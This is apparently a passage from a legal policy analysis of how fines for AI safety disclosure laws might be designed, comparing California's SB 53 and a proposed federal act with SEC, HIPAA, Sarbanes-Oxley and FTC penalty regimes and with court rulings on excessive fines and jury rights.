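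| Ability to pay | Yes | Yes |

A court would probably uphold the first fine and almost certainly strike down the second. A rich company's ability to pay helps the state justify a large fine, but it cannot make up for a trivial offense. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a punitive damages case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a defendant's wealth cannot justify an otherwise unconstitutional award. It also held that a state generally may not punish conduct that was lawful where it occurred. Those rulings do not directly govern fines set by a legislature, but a developer would cite them against a California penalty calculated from worldwide sales. The state could reply that it uses revenue only to measure the company's size and that the offense happened in California.

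Courts usually give legislatures considerable room to set penalties. In *Yates v. Pinellas Hematology & Oncology*, a 2021 case about false claims for medical payments, a federal appeals court upheld about $1.18 million in penalties and damages although the government had lost only $755.54. The clinic had submitted 214 false claims, and the statute set a minimum penalty for each. The $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson also survived an excessive-fines challenge.

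A court reviewing a daily penalty must decide whether to examine the total or the amount for each day. In *Dami Hospitality* (2019), a motel that had gone without workers' compensation insurance for years was fined $250 to $500 a day, or about $841,000 in total. The Colorado Supreme Court examined the daily amount, asking whether each day's fine was proportionate to that day's harm or risk. Under that approach, the example firm could not defeat a $90 million fine for a transparency report 90 days late just by arguing that the total is too large. The government would have to show that each day's delay justified $1 million.

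### Fair notice

Constitutional due process requires the government to give fair warning of what the law forbids and how severely it may punish a violation. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court accepted the agency's reading of an unclear rule on chemical disposal but canceled the company's fine because the rule had not given adequate warning of that reading. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside penalties and findings against television networks on similar grounds, after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) applied a new policy on brief indecency to earlier broadcasts.

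OpenAI could use this argument if California sued over the framework that the company called ambiguous, but its case would be weaker than General Electric's because OpenAI wrote the unclear words. The argument is stronger when the unclear term is one that the legislature left undefined, such as "subsequent" in New York's law.

A court is more likely to take complaints about an unclear rule seriously when the cap is high, since such a rule can do much more damage with a $1.5 billion maximum than with a $1 million maximum. The Commission took a gentler approach to uncertainty in the X case, rejecting X's claim that the law was unclear but reducing the fine because the law was new. An American statute could direct courts to treat an honest disagreement about an untested rule as a reason for a lower penalty.

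### The right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases in federal court. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a company or person facing a federal civil penalty can have a jury decide whether there was a violation, while a judge sets the amount. The July FRONTIER Act satisfies this rule because the government would have to sue in court.

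A federal agency may not be able to impose these fines through its own hearings. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had ordered a hedge fund manager and his firm to pay $300,000 for fraud after a hearing before its own judge. The Supreme Court held that they had a right to a jury trial. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), this was mainly because civil penalties are meant to punish, which was traditionally the work of courts with juries, and because securities fraud closely resembles common-law fraud.

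A knowingly false safety report resembles fraud too, so a federal AI regulator probably could not impose a binding fine for one. A fine for a missing report might be easier to defend, because failing to file a form has no close common-law equivalent. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court let an agency impose penalties for breaking workplace safety rules that also had none. But in *Jarkesy* the Court treated exceptions to the jury right cautiously, so a drafter should rely on this one no more than necessary.

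On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court clarified what agencies may still do in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc*. The FCC had assessed penalties of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon for failing to protect customers' location data. The companies paid and then argued that they should have had a jury. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for eight justices that the FCC's orders were lawful because they did not require anyone to pay. A company can ignore such an order. The Justice Department may then sue within five years, and a jury hears the case afresh without having to defer to the FCC's findings. No interest accrues in the meantime, and the FCC can't hold the unpaid order against the company.

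Congress could give an AI regulator the same power. The Congressional Research Service also suggests letting a company choose between an agency hearing and federal court, or letting the agency bring its own lawsuits. Under the FCC's method, experts can investigate and publish a reasoned finding early, which is useful when the dispute is about a model's abilities. But a company that expects to win, or expects the Justice Department not to sue, now has little reason to pay. Because every case must go through another office before the company has to pay, payment is less likely, and the fine must be larger to deter violations.

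For the same reason, Congress could not simply copy the AI Act, which gives juries no role. The European Commission investigates the company, decides whether it broke the law and sets the fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine and cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Seventh Amendment does not bind the states, so *Jarkesy* does not apply to New York's $1,000-a-day administrative penalty, but state constitutions have their own jury rules. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), California's Supreme Court held that defendants have no right to a jury in penalty suits under the Unfair Competition Law, partly because that law mainly provides for injunctions and other equitable relief. A developer would have a better argument for a jury under SB 53, because its penalty clause provides only for money.

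### Which designs are most exposed

The Excessive Fines Clause limits the fine a court orders, not the maximum it could have ordered, so a 3 percent cap is probably valid as written if the judge can order much less. An automatic fine is far more vulnerable. If a statute required every company with a false or missing document to pay 1 percent of its revenue, a court would have to fine a company with $50 billion in revenue $500 million for a wrong release date, or hold the statute unconstitutional in that case. The forfeiture in Bajakajian had the same defect, because the statute required forfeiture of all the cash whatever the reason for not reporting it.

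Daily penalties with no limit on the total can also be challenged as disproportionate. The July FRONTIER Act lets a judge order less than $1 million a day, which helps protect it from such a challenge, but it gives the judge no factors to consider. A court reviewing a $455 million fine for one omission from a report would have little basis for finding the amount proportionate. Listing penalty factors in the statute would help the government defend the fine.

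A cap based on training cost or AI spending is somewhat vulnerable to a constitutional challenge, because a company can fairly argue that its spending on computers has little to do with a false statement. A multiple of the gain is easier to defend than any percentage, since the amount is based on the violation itself and Congress has used this method for decades. The fixed state caps are the safest, because $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold.

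The right to a jury depends on who imposes the fine, so even a low fine can be challenged. A federal agency that imposed and collected its own penalties for false safety statements would face a serious challenge even at California's $1 million. The SEC had ordered less than a third of that amount in *Jarkesy*.

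## Grading the fine by fault, with the SEC as the model

One maximum penalty has to serve for both the employee who pasted in old test scores and the managers who hid a dangerous result. Many American statutes instead raise the maximum with the violator's fault. Lawyers distinguish four standards:

| Standard | What the government must prove about fault | Example: a transparency report understates a model's weapons-related ability |
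|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Nothing | The figure was wrong |
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care | Nobody compared the figure with the test data |
| Recklessness | The company ignored an obvious and serious risk | An engineer warned that the figure looked wrong, and managers published it unchecked |
| Knowledge | The company knew the truth | Managers had seen the real result |

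A legislature can penalize only violations that meet one of these standards of fault, as the July FRONTIER Act does for false statements, which means a careless company pays nothing. Or it can penalize every violation and set the maximum according to fault, so that a careless company still pays, but less than one that lied. Congress took the second approach for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors.

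### What a company knows

A company has no mind of its own, so a court has to decide whose knowledge counts. What an employee learns on the job usually counts as the employer's knowledge. That rule is hard to apply when no one employee knows all the relevant facts. Suppose an engineer at the example firm learns that a model has crossed a danger threshold but never sees the transparency report. A colleague, relying on last week's test, writes in the report that the model stayed below the threshold, and neither of them knows that the report is false.

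In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court upheld a bank's conviction for not filing legally required reports on a customer who had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several checks at once. The court approved an instruction telling the jury that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them. On that view, the example firm knew its report was false.

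In fraud cases, courts have been less willing to combine what different employees knew. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire* (2004), an appeals court looked for the guilty state of mind in the individuals who made or approved a statement or supplied information for it. In *United States v. Science Applications International* (2010), another held that the government could not prove a contractor had knowingly made false claims for payment by combining the knowledge of several innocent employees. The example firm would probably avoid liability under either decision.

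A drafter can settle much of this by defining "knowingly". The False Claims Act, which covers fraud against the federal government, defines it to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and requires no intent to defraud. Under a definition like that, the state could argue that the developer was reckless to publish the report without asking the testing team for its latest results. A stricter clause could treat the developer as knowing whatever its testing staff knew on the day of publication. That would penalize the developer for failing to pass a result along internally, which it can largely control.

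### The SEC's three tiers

In *SEC v. Smith*, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire summarized the test for each tier. The maximums below come from the SEC's *Inflation Adjustments to the Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025). The SEC's *No Adjustment to Civil Monetary Penalty Amounts* (2026) confirms that they still apply, because the missing inflation figure that prevented EPA's adjustment also prevented the SEC's.

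| Tier | Test | Maximum per violation, company | Maximum per violation, individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Any violation | $118,225 | $11,823 |
| Second | Fraud, deceit, manipulation, or deliberate or reckless disregard of a regulatory requirement | $591,127 | $118,225 |
| Third | Second-tier conduct that also caused substantial losses to others or a significant risk of them | $1,182,251 | $236,451 |

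A court can use more than one tier in a single case. In 2014 a federal judge fined Fabrice Tourre, a former Goldman Sachs trader, $650,000 for misleading investors about a mortgage-based investment. The judge imposed the third-tier maximum at the time, $130,000, for each of three offers, and the second-tier maximum, $65,000, for each of four others that had not caused or risked substantial losses.

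California's $1 million cap is only a little below the SEC's highest fixed amount, but a court in an SEC case can exceed the fixed amount in any tier, up to the defendant's gross gain from the violation. If the example firm had broken a securities law to gain its $200 million, the maximum would be at least $200 million. The SEC can also argue that "gross" means the firm may not deduct its costs. On that reading, if the early release brought in $500 million of extra revenue, the maximum would be $500 million.

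The SEC can separately ask the court to make the firm surrender its net profit. The fine and the surrendered profit could total $700 million, but if the firm has a 25 percent chance of paying, its expected cost is $175 million, which is less than its gain and so too little to deter it. If the court measured both by net profit, the expected cost would be $100 million.

Only a court can impose the gain-based maximum. The SEC's administrative judges have to count "each act or omission" and apply the fixed amounts, as *Calculating SEC Civil Money Penalties* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016) explains. This limit has mattered less since *SEC v. Jarkesy* sent contested fraud penalties to court.

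Maximum fines for auditors of public companies are higher and rise more steeply with fault. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the SEC supervises, can fine an audit firm up to $3,482,201 for an ordinary violation and up to $26,116,495 for intentional, reckless or repeatedly negligent conduct. A drafter who relies on outside auditors to check AI developers could copy that structure, since the July FRONTIER Act sets no fine for a verification organization that lies.

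The SEC's list also includes a penalty of $698 a day for certain companies that fail to file required reports. The example firm takes in that much in less than half a second. The SEC can impose a much stronger sanction on a company that stops filing by revoking the registration that allows brokers to trade its shares.

### Whether to fine the company or its managers

The tiers set maximums but don't settle when the SEC should fine a company at all. The difficulty is that shareholders bear the cost of a corporate fine, and in a typical accounting fraud some of those shareholders are the victims. In a statement on corporate penalties, the SEC (2006) said it would give most weight to two questions: whether the company benefited directly from the violation, and whether a penalty would compensate injured shareholders or hurt them further. It listed seven other factors:

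- the need to deter that type of offense;
- the injury to innocent people;
- how widely people in the company took part;
- their intent;
- how hard the offense is to detect;
- what the company did to put things right;
- its cooperation with the authorities.

The SEC issued *Statement of Chairman Cox Concerning Objective Standards for Corporate Penalties* (Cox, 2006) alongside two settlements with software companies accused of fraud. Cox announced that one company would pay $50 million. The other would pay nothing, but the SEC would pursue the individuals responsible.

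Most of these factors favor fining an AI developer that lies about safety. If the example firm skips an evaluation to release a model early, its shareholders gain $200 million, and most of the people at risk own no shares. The lie is also hard to detect, which the SEC treats as a reason for a penalty, in line with the formula that divides the gain by the chance of paying. Intent and the number of people involved could weigh against fining the company. If one manager faked a result and deceived everyone else, penalizing that manager would make more sense than imposing a large fine on the company. None of the three state penalty clauses applies to individual managers.

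### Boeing, Yahoo and the late filers

The SEC's closest precedent for a false safety statement is its case against Boeing. Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Investigators found that one cause of the first crash was MCAS, a flight-control function that activated repeatedly and unintentionally after a sensor malfunctioned. Cooley PubCo's *Boeing settles SEC antifraud charges* (2022) reports that an internal safety board examined this problem in November 2018, including the heavy workload it placed on the crew and their limited time to respond. Boeing still assured the public in a press release that month that the aircraft was safe. It made more misleading statements in an analyst call and a press conference after the second crash.

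In September 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million, and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, $1 million. In announcing the settlement, the SEC (2022) said both had known MCAS was an ongoing safety issue, but it charged them only with negligence. NYU SEED's *The Boeing Company* quotes the order as describing a "failure to exercise reasonable care" in statements to the public. Neither defendant admitted or denied the findings, according to American Machinist's *SEC Fines Boeing, Ex-CEO Over 737 MAX Statements* (2022).

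Although the SEC had evidence of knowledge inside Boeing, it settled for a negligence charge, which didn't require it to prove knowledge. Such a charge is easier to win and easier for a company to accept. Under a statute that penalized only knowing falsehoods, the SEC would have had to prove what Boeing's executives understood or bring no case.

Boeing's $200 million penalty is hard to fit into the SEC's tiers. Negligence normally supports only a first-tier penalty, and at today's first-tier maximum for a company, reaching that sum would take about 1,700 violations. The SEC described misleading statements on only a handful of occasions. Boeing consented to the sum, so no court had to explain it. The penalty was for misleading investors rather than for the crashes, and it equaled about 0.3 percent of Boeing's revenue that year. It was also 200 times California's cap for a false safety statement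 of any kind.

Yahoo's case was about failing to disclose an incident. In December 2014 its security staff learned that Russian hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of user accounts, and they told senior managers and lawyers. Yahoo didn't tell investors until September 2016, when it was selling its main business to Verizon. In the meantime, its reports described data breaches as a risk without revealing that one had already happened. Verizon then cut the purchase price by $350 million. In 2018 Yahoo's successor, Altaba, agreed to pay the SEC $35 million, again on a negligence charge and without admitting or denying the findings. If the whole price cut reflected the value of keeping the breach secret, the penalty was a tenth of that value.

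Penalties for lateness are much smaller. In September 2024 the SEC settled with 23 companies and individuals over late reports about holdings and trades in public companies' stock. The companies paid between $40,000 and $750,000 each. The SEC did not have to prove fault, because the filing deadlines apply whatever the reason for missing them.

A late filing can be very profitable. When the SEC sued Elon Musk in January 2025 for disclosing a large stake in Twitter 11 days late, it alleged that the delay had saved him at least $150 million on the shares he bought in the meantime. The gain-based maximum allows a fine based on that saving without proof of fraud, since it applies even in the first tier. Under a scale of fixed amounts graded only by fault, the delay would count as a minor violation.

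### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading publicly in November 2026, which brought its safety statements more fully under securities law. Private companies also may not lie to people who buy their shares, so the change is partly one of degree. But the company now has many more investors who can claim that a false statement misled them, and several rules with different standards of fault apply:

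| Rule | Statements covered | Fault required |
|---|---|---|
| Section 11 of the Securities Act | The registration statement for the share sale | None for the company |
| Section 17(a) of the Securities Act | Statements used in selling securities | Negligence for some charges |
| Rule 10b-5 | Public statements investors would rely on, such as a safety report or blog post | Knowledge or recklessness |

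Investors can sue under the first and third of these rules, but only the attorney general can enforce SB 53. If investors buy $80 billion of a developer's shares while a false safety report keeps the price 1 percent too high, they overpay by $800 million. That is also the fine needed to deter the example firm when it has a 25 percent chance of paying. A class action could recover some of the overpayment without any new AI statute.

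Securities law is still an incomplete substitute for a disclosure penalty. It protects investors, so a false statement violates it only if the statement would matter to a reasonable investor. A hidden result showing that a model helps with biological weapons might alarm public health officials but leave the share price unchanged. The Supreme Court also held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that leaving out required information violates Rule 10b-5 only if the omission makes the company's other statements misleading. A company that never publishes a transparency report may therefore violate SB 53 without violating Rule 10b-5.

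A listed company must also report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. The theft of a frontier model's weights could well qualify even if nobody was hurt, so investors might learn of an incident that SB 53 doesn't require the company to report to California.

### Fault in the AI laws

The state laws and the July FRONTIER Act use fault mainly to decide whether a company owes a penalty, and none of them sets a higher maximum for worse intentions.

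| Failure | State laws | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or late document | Strict liability | Strict liability |
| Framework not followed | Strict liability | Strict liability |
| Incident not reported in time | Strict liability once the clock starts | Strict liability once the clock starts |
| False statement | Close to negligence | Knowledge |

SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so its ban works much like a negligence rule, except that the developer would probably have to prove it was careful.

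The incident rules require no fault, but the reporting deadline still depends on when someone learns of the incident. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the 15-day reporting period runs from "discovering" the incident, and the act does not specify who must discover it. If an engineer notices on March 1 that a model has evaded its controls, and the legal department hears on March 20, the report on that day is either already late or due in 15 days. Naming the employees whose discovery counts would settle this.

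The FRONTIER Act's combination of standards can also make a careless report cheaper for a firm than a missing one. Suppose the example firm is about to release a model and hasn't finished checking the test results in its transparency report. If it releases the model without the report, it can owe up to $1 million a day, with no proof of fault required. If it publishes the unchecked figures and they turn out to be wrong, it has not "knowingly" made a false statement, so publishing them is cheaper unless its framework required the check. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the outside auditors to sign to certify their results, but it doesn't require anyone at the developer to certify the transparency report.

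### The graded penalties California dropped

California came close to enacting fault tiers. The version of SB 53 in print in early July 2025 left the amounts blank but set a separate maximum for "willful or reckless" violations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered this enforcement section too vague, and on July 16 it published amendments, which Senator Wiener had accepted, that graded the penalty by knowledge and danger:

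| | No material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe | Such a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing violation | $10,000, with a chance to correct a first violation | $100,000 |
| Knowing violation | $100,000 | $1 million for the first, $10 million for each later one |

For a first violation in the lowest tier, the developer would have owed nothing if it corrected the problem within 30 days of a notice from the attorney general. Publishing a missing document late would have counted as a correction. Auditors who broke the act could have owed up to $10,000.

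By September 5, a single cap of $1 million had replaced the tiers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its September analysis that the bill previously had a "multitiered approach," but the only reason it gave for the change, as for the lower maximum, was to address opponents' concerns. A single cap is simpler, and a court can consider knowledge when it judges "severity," but the committee mentioned neither point.

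The change did not help companies across the board. The $10 million maximum had applied only to repeated, knowing and dangerous violations, and a first violation of that kind already had a maximum of $1 million. For everything else, the maximum went up:

| Violation | July draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless late report, first time | Nothing if corrected after notice, otherwise $10,000 | $1 million |
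| Careless and dangerous omission | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing lie that creates no danger | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous lie, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous lie, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

Three industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to the September version because a company could owe $1 million for "a possible paperwork error," and they asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The criticism was fair, but the July tiers would have addressed most of it. Compared with those tiers, the industry ended up with a maximum fine 100 times higher for harmless lateness and one-tenth as high for the worst repeat offenders.

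The July draft had serious faults of its own. It replaced "willful or reckless" with "knowing," so a developer that ignored an engineer's warning might not have met that standard. It also required the state to show that the violation itself created a material risk. A company that hid a weapons-test result could have argued that the model, not the false report, created the risk. If a court had agreed, the maximum fine for a deliberate lie about a weapons test would have been $100,000. A better test would be whether the false statement *concerned* a material risk.

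The amounts would not have deterred the example firm either. Grading by fault can rank violations correctly, but it cannot make the top penalty large enough to deter if the legislature picks a low figure.

### Four tiers in health privacy law

HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, comes closer to penalizing companies that choose not to look for violations. It has four penalty tiers, and a hospital or insurer can be in the lowest only if it would not have discovered the violation even with reasonable care. The amounts below are the original ones, which inflation adjustments have since raised by more than 40 percent.

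| Fault | Minimum per violation | Yearly limit for identical violations |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know, and would not have known with reasonable diligence | $100 | $25,000 |
| Knew or should have known, but without willful neglect | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Willful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| Willful neglect, not corrected within 30 days | $50,000 | $1.5 million |

Willful neglect means a conscious failure to comply or reckless indifference to the duty to comply. The yearly limits for the first three tiers follow a policy the Department of Health and Human Services adopted in 2019. Before that, it applied the $1.5 million limit to all four tiers.

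Under HIPAA, a violator that corrects the problem within 30 days owes nothing unless it acted with willful neglect. The 30 days begin when it knew of the violation or should have known, which gives a company a reason to find its own mistakes. Under SB 53's July draft, the 30 days would have begun only when the attorney general sent a notice, so a developer could have left a report unpublished until the state complained.

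With these minimums, a hospital that makes thousands of identical small errors could owe a large sum if there were no yearly limit. An AI statute that requires few documents has less need for minimums, and a minimum high enough to matter to a large developer could be excessive for a trivial error.

### Making someone sign

Another way to deal with scattered knowledge is to require a senior person to collect it. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign its annual and quarterly reports. Under section 302 they certify four main things:

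- they have reviewed the report;
- to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission;
- they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated the procedures that bring important information to them;
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by people with important roles in those controls.

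The third certification makes ignorance harder to use as a defense. An executive who never set up a way to hear bad news has signed a false statement about the company's procedures, even if the financial figures in the report looked correct. To protect themselves, many executives require the managers below them to sign similar certificates, which leads managers to report problems up through the company.

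Section 906 adds criminal penalties for officers who certify a financial report knowing that it doesn't meet the law's requirements. They face up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the false certification was willful. Prosecutors have found section 906 hard to use. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to face trial for false certification, was acquitted in 2005 although several of his subordinates had pleaded guilty to fraud. Certification probably has more effect by changing how information moves inside a company than by sending executives to prison.

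Anthropic's chief executive and chief financial officer now have to certify its quarterly and annual reports, but not a transparency report on the company's website. An AI statute could require the executive responsible for safety to certify that the transparency report matches the test results and that staff had a working way to report contrary evidence. In the example of the engineer and the writer, that executive would have had to ask the engineer's team before signing. Certification would also hold accountable an executive who earns a bonus for an early launch while shareholders pay the fine. But executives might sign whatever the lawyers draft, or have the lawyers remove every claim the executives cannot personally verify.

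The general federal false-statements law, 18 U.S.C. § 1001, applies even to statements that no one has certified or sworn to. Prosecutors need only show that the lie was capable of influencing an agency's decision, even if the agency did not believe it. The law also covers a deliberate scheme to conceal a material fact that a person had a duty to disclose. But it applies only to federal matters, so it would cover a false incident report made to the Commerce Department under a federal act, but not normally the same report made to California's Office of Emergency Services.

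In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS, and it agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. The charge was conspiracy to defraud the United States, not a violation of § 1001. Prosecutors later tried one of the pilots for fraud, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Boeing could settle based on its employees' conduct, but to convict an individual, prosecutors had to prove that person's intent beyond a reasonable doubt.

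### Candor under each standard

The choice of standard affects what companies write as well as what they pay. Suppose the example firm is honest and careful, but one in 100 specific claims in its transparency reports is materially wrong. A report with 200 such claims contains two errors on average. Under strict liability, with a $1 million fine for each error and a 25 percent chance of paying it, the report costs the firm an expected $500,000. Cutting the report to 20 claims reduces that to $50,000. If the fine were $100 million, the same cut would save an expected $45 million, so the firm's lawyers would insist on it.

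A knowledge standard removes that reason to be vague but gives firms a reason not to test. Suppose a weapons test costs $2 million and has a 30 percent chance of revealing a danger that would delay release by four weeks, at a cost of $200 million. Running the test costs the firm an expected $62 million, which is $2 million plus 30 percent of $200 million. If the firm doesn't run it, it cannot knowingly misreport the result. Courts treat willful blindness as knowledge, but in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) the Supreme Court limited this to people who believe a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. A firm that never ordered the test might not meet that definition. If the firm had promised in its framework to run the test, skipping it would break the promise, but strict enforcement of the framework gives the firm a reason not to make that promise.

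Some evidence suggests that companies disclose more when they face less liability for honest mistakes. In 1995 Congress protected public companies from private suits over many financial forecasts, including those made without actual knowledge that they were false. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson studied 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies and found that more of them issued sales and earnings forecasts after the change. This supports protecting good-faith statements about uncertain matters, such as how dangerous a model might become. It gives less support for protecting statements about past test results, which a company can check before publishing them. The comparison is also limited because companies profit from telling investors about good prospects but may gain nothing from telling the public about a dangerous ability.

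For false statements, negligence is the best starting point. A careful firm can then make 200 specific claims without expecting to be fined for the two that are wrong, provided the court judges its care fairly. Ignorance is no defense if the firm failed to check. The drawback is uncertainty about how much checking is enough, which a regulator could reduce by publishing a standard procedure. Recklessness and knowledge should then raise the maximum fine. If both are in the same tier, as they are for the SEC, the government does not have to prove which executive had read the relevant test result.

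Strict liability suits missing documents better, because a company can easily tell whether it has published a report. Strict liability also does little harm to candor if the fine for a short, innocent delay is small. Breaches of a safety framework are a harder case. A negligence standard would protect a developer that made an ambitious promise and tried hard to keep it, but would still penalize one that skipped an evaluation to meet a launch date.

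A fault standard alone cannot make a vague report informative, because a sentence such as "we conduct appropriate testing" is almost impossible to prove false. Vague language can still mislead. Yahoo's general warnings about data breaches were misleading because it already knew of one. A developer would mislead readers in the same way if it wrote that its models "may" escape from tests after dozens had done so. But a company with no such secret can be as vague as the law allows, so the statute also has to list the results, dates and methods a report must contain. Omitting one is then a missing disclosure, which the state can penalize without proving that anything the company wrote was false.

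## Orders before fines, with the FTC as the model

A legislature can also order a company to fix its disclosures and fine it only if it disobeys. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive practices across most of the American economy, works largely this way. If the example firm has never been under an FTC order and publishes a false safety claim, the agency can usually make it stop but can't fine it. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *What Can You Buy for $51,744* tells advertisers that deceptive advertising alone doesn't normally lead to a civil penalty, but breaking an FTC rule or consent order can.

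The FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" without listing them. Congress chose broad words so the agency could deal with new kinds of deception. In return, a company usually gets a specific order before it faces a penalty. The order sets out what the company may not do, which largely answers the fair-notice objection that developers could raise against undefined terms in the state AI laws.

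### Three routes to a penalty

| Route | What the government must prove | Could it cover a first false safety claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of an order | The company was under a final FTC order and broke it | No |
| Breach of a rule | The company broke an FTC rule and knew, or should have known from the circumstances, that the rule forbade its conduct | Only if a rule covers safety claims |
| Notice of penalty offenses | The FTC had already found the conduct unlawful in a contested case, and the company knew that | Possibly |

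The maximum penalty on each route is $53,088 per violation, according to eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025). If a company keeps disobeying an order or rule, each day counts as a separate violation.

National Law Review's *How the FTC Calculates Monetary Civil Penalties for Rule Violations* (2026) lists the rules that can lead to penalties, which cover subjects such as "Made in USA" labels, telemarketing, online subscriptions and customer reviews. A new rule on AI safety claims would probably take the FTC years. Congress can avoid that delay by stating in a statute that the FTC must treat a violation as the breach of a rule. It did this in the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent. A similar provision in an AI statute would let the government seek a penalty for a first false transparency report.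 But it would take about 3,770 violations, at $53,088 each, to match the example firm's $200 million gain.

Under the third route, the FTC sends companies a notice summarizing its earlier decisions, so that they can't later plead ignorance. In 2023 it sent one about unsupported product claims to roughly 670 companies. If an AI developer had received that notice and then claimed without evidence that an outside laboratory tested every model, the FTC could seek a penalty for the first offense. The developer would reply that it couldn't have learned from decisions about ordinary consumer products how much evidence a claim about biological weapons requires. It could also dispute the facts of the earlier cases if it was not a party to them. Settlements don't count as earlier decisions, which limits this route because the FTC settles most of its cases.

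For breaches of rules and notices, the FTC Act requires the court to consider the company's culpability, its history of similar conduct, its ability to pay, the effect on its ability to stay in business, and anything else that justice requires. This list omits the company's gain, but the list courts have developed for breaches of orders includes it. In *United States v. Reader's Digest* (1981), a federal appeals court weighed the company's good or bad faith, the injury to the public, its ability to pay, the need to take away its gains, and the need to uphold the FTC's authority. The publisher had mailed about 17.9 million imitation checks in breach of an order. The court treated each one as a violation and upheld a penalty of $1.75 million, or about 10 cents per check.

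Until 2021 the FTC got around its lack of fines by going straight to court under a section of the FTC Act that authorizes injunctions and persuading judges to make companies return money as well. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case against a payday lender whom a lower court had ordered to pay about $1.27 billion, the Supreme Court unanimously held that the section authorizes only injunctions. To recover money where no rule applies, the FTC must now win an administrative order first and then prove in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The decision made civil penalties more important to the agency. Crowell & Moring's *How Much Could Violating a FTC Rule Cost You “$50,120 Per Violation”?* (2023) told clients to expect the larger penalties to affect them because the FTC was bringing more cases.

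A drafter who wants courts to be able to make an AI developer give up its profits should therefore say so expressly in the bill. The July FRONTIER Act authorizes "an injunction ensuring compliance," and after *AMG* a court would be unlikely to read those words as allowing monetary relief.

### Facebook's second offense

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it. Facebook settled without paying anything. The final order, issued in August 2012, barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required a privacy program, with an outside assessment every two years for 20 years.

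Facebook then continued to let apps collect data about their users' friends, including friends who had restricted access to their information. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data on up to 87 million people this way. The FTC investigated after newspapers reported this in 2018, and in July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the 2012 order, among other violations.

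At the then maximum of $42,530 per violation, a $5 billion penalty required about 118,000 violations. Counting the breach as one continuing violation that accrued daily from the 2012 order would have allowed only about $108 million. The government therefore had to count violations by user or by separate deception, although no court had to approve that count because the case settled.

Google and Twitter also paid penalties for breaking FTC privacy orders. None of the three companies had paid a penalty when it first agreed to an order.

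| Company | First order | Penalty for breaking it | Share of the previous year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2011 | $22.5 million in August 2012 | 0.06% |
| Facebook | August 2012 | $5 billion in July 2019 | 9% |
| Twitter | March 2011 | $150 million in May 2022 | 3% |

Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the Facebook settlement. Rohit Chopra argued that the penalty might be smaller than what Facebook had gained, that the settlement protected executives from liability, and that it left the company's incentives unchanged. Rebecca Slaughter would have sued both Facebook and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The majority answered that the penalty equaled about 23 percent of Facebook's 2018 profit and that a court would probably have ordered less. Facebook's share price rose on the day newspapers first reported the amount.

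The new order may have mattered more than the fine. It created an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board and required Zuckerberg to certify compliance every quarter, with personal liability for a false certification. But the seven years between the two orders are a serious problem for copying this method in AI, because a frontier developer may release a dozen models in that time.

### Fines for missing filings

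The FTC also enforces two daily fines that closely resemble a penalty for a missing AI disclosure. One applies to companies that ignore its demands for special reports. The agency must send the company a notice of default, and if the report is still missing 30 days later, the company owes $698 a day. The other applies to large mergers, where the parties must notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days, before closing the deal. If they close without filing, they can owe up to $53,088 a day.

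| Filing | Daily fine | Maximum if 90 days late |
|---|---|---|
| FTC special report | $698, starting 30 days after notice | $41,880, with notice on the first day |
| New York disclosure statement | $1,000 | $90,000 |
| July FRONTIER Act registration | $10,000 | $900,000 |
| Merger notification | Up to $53,088 | $4.8 million |
| July FRONTIER Act transparency report | Up to $1 million | $90 million |

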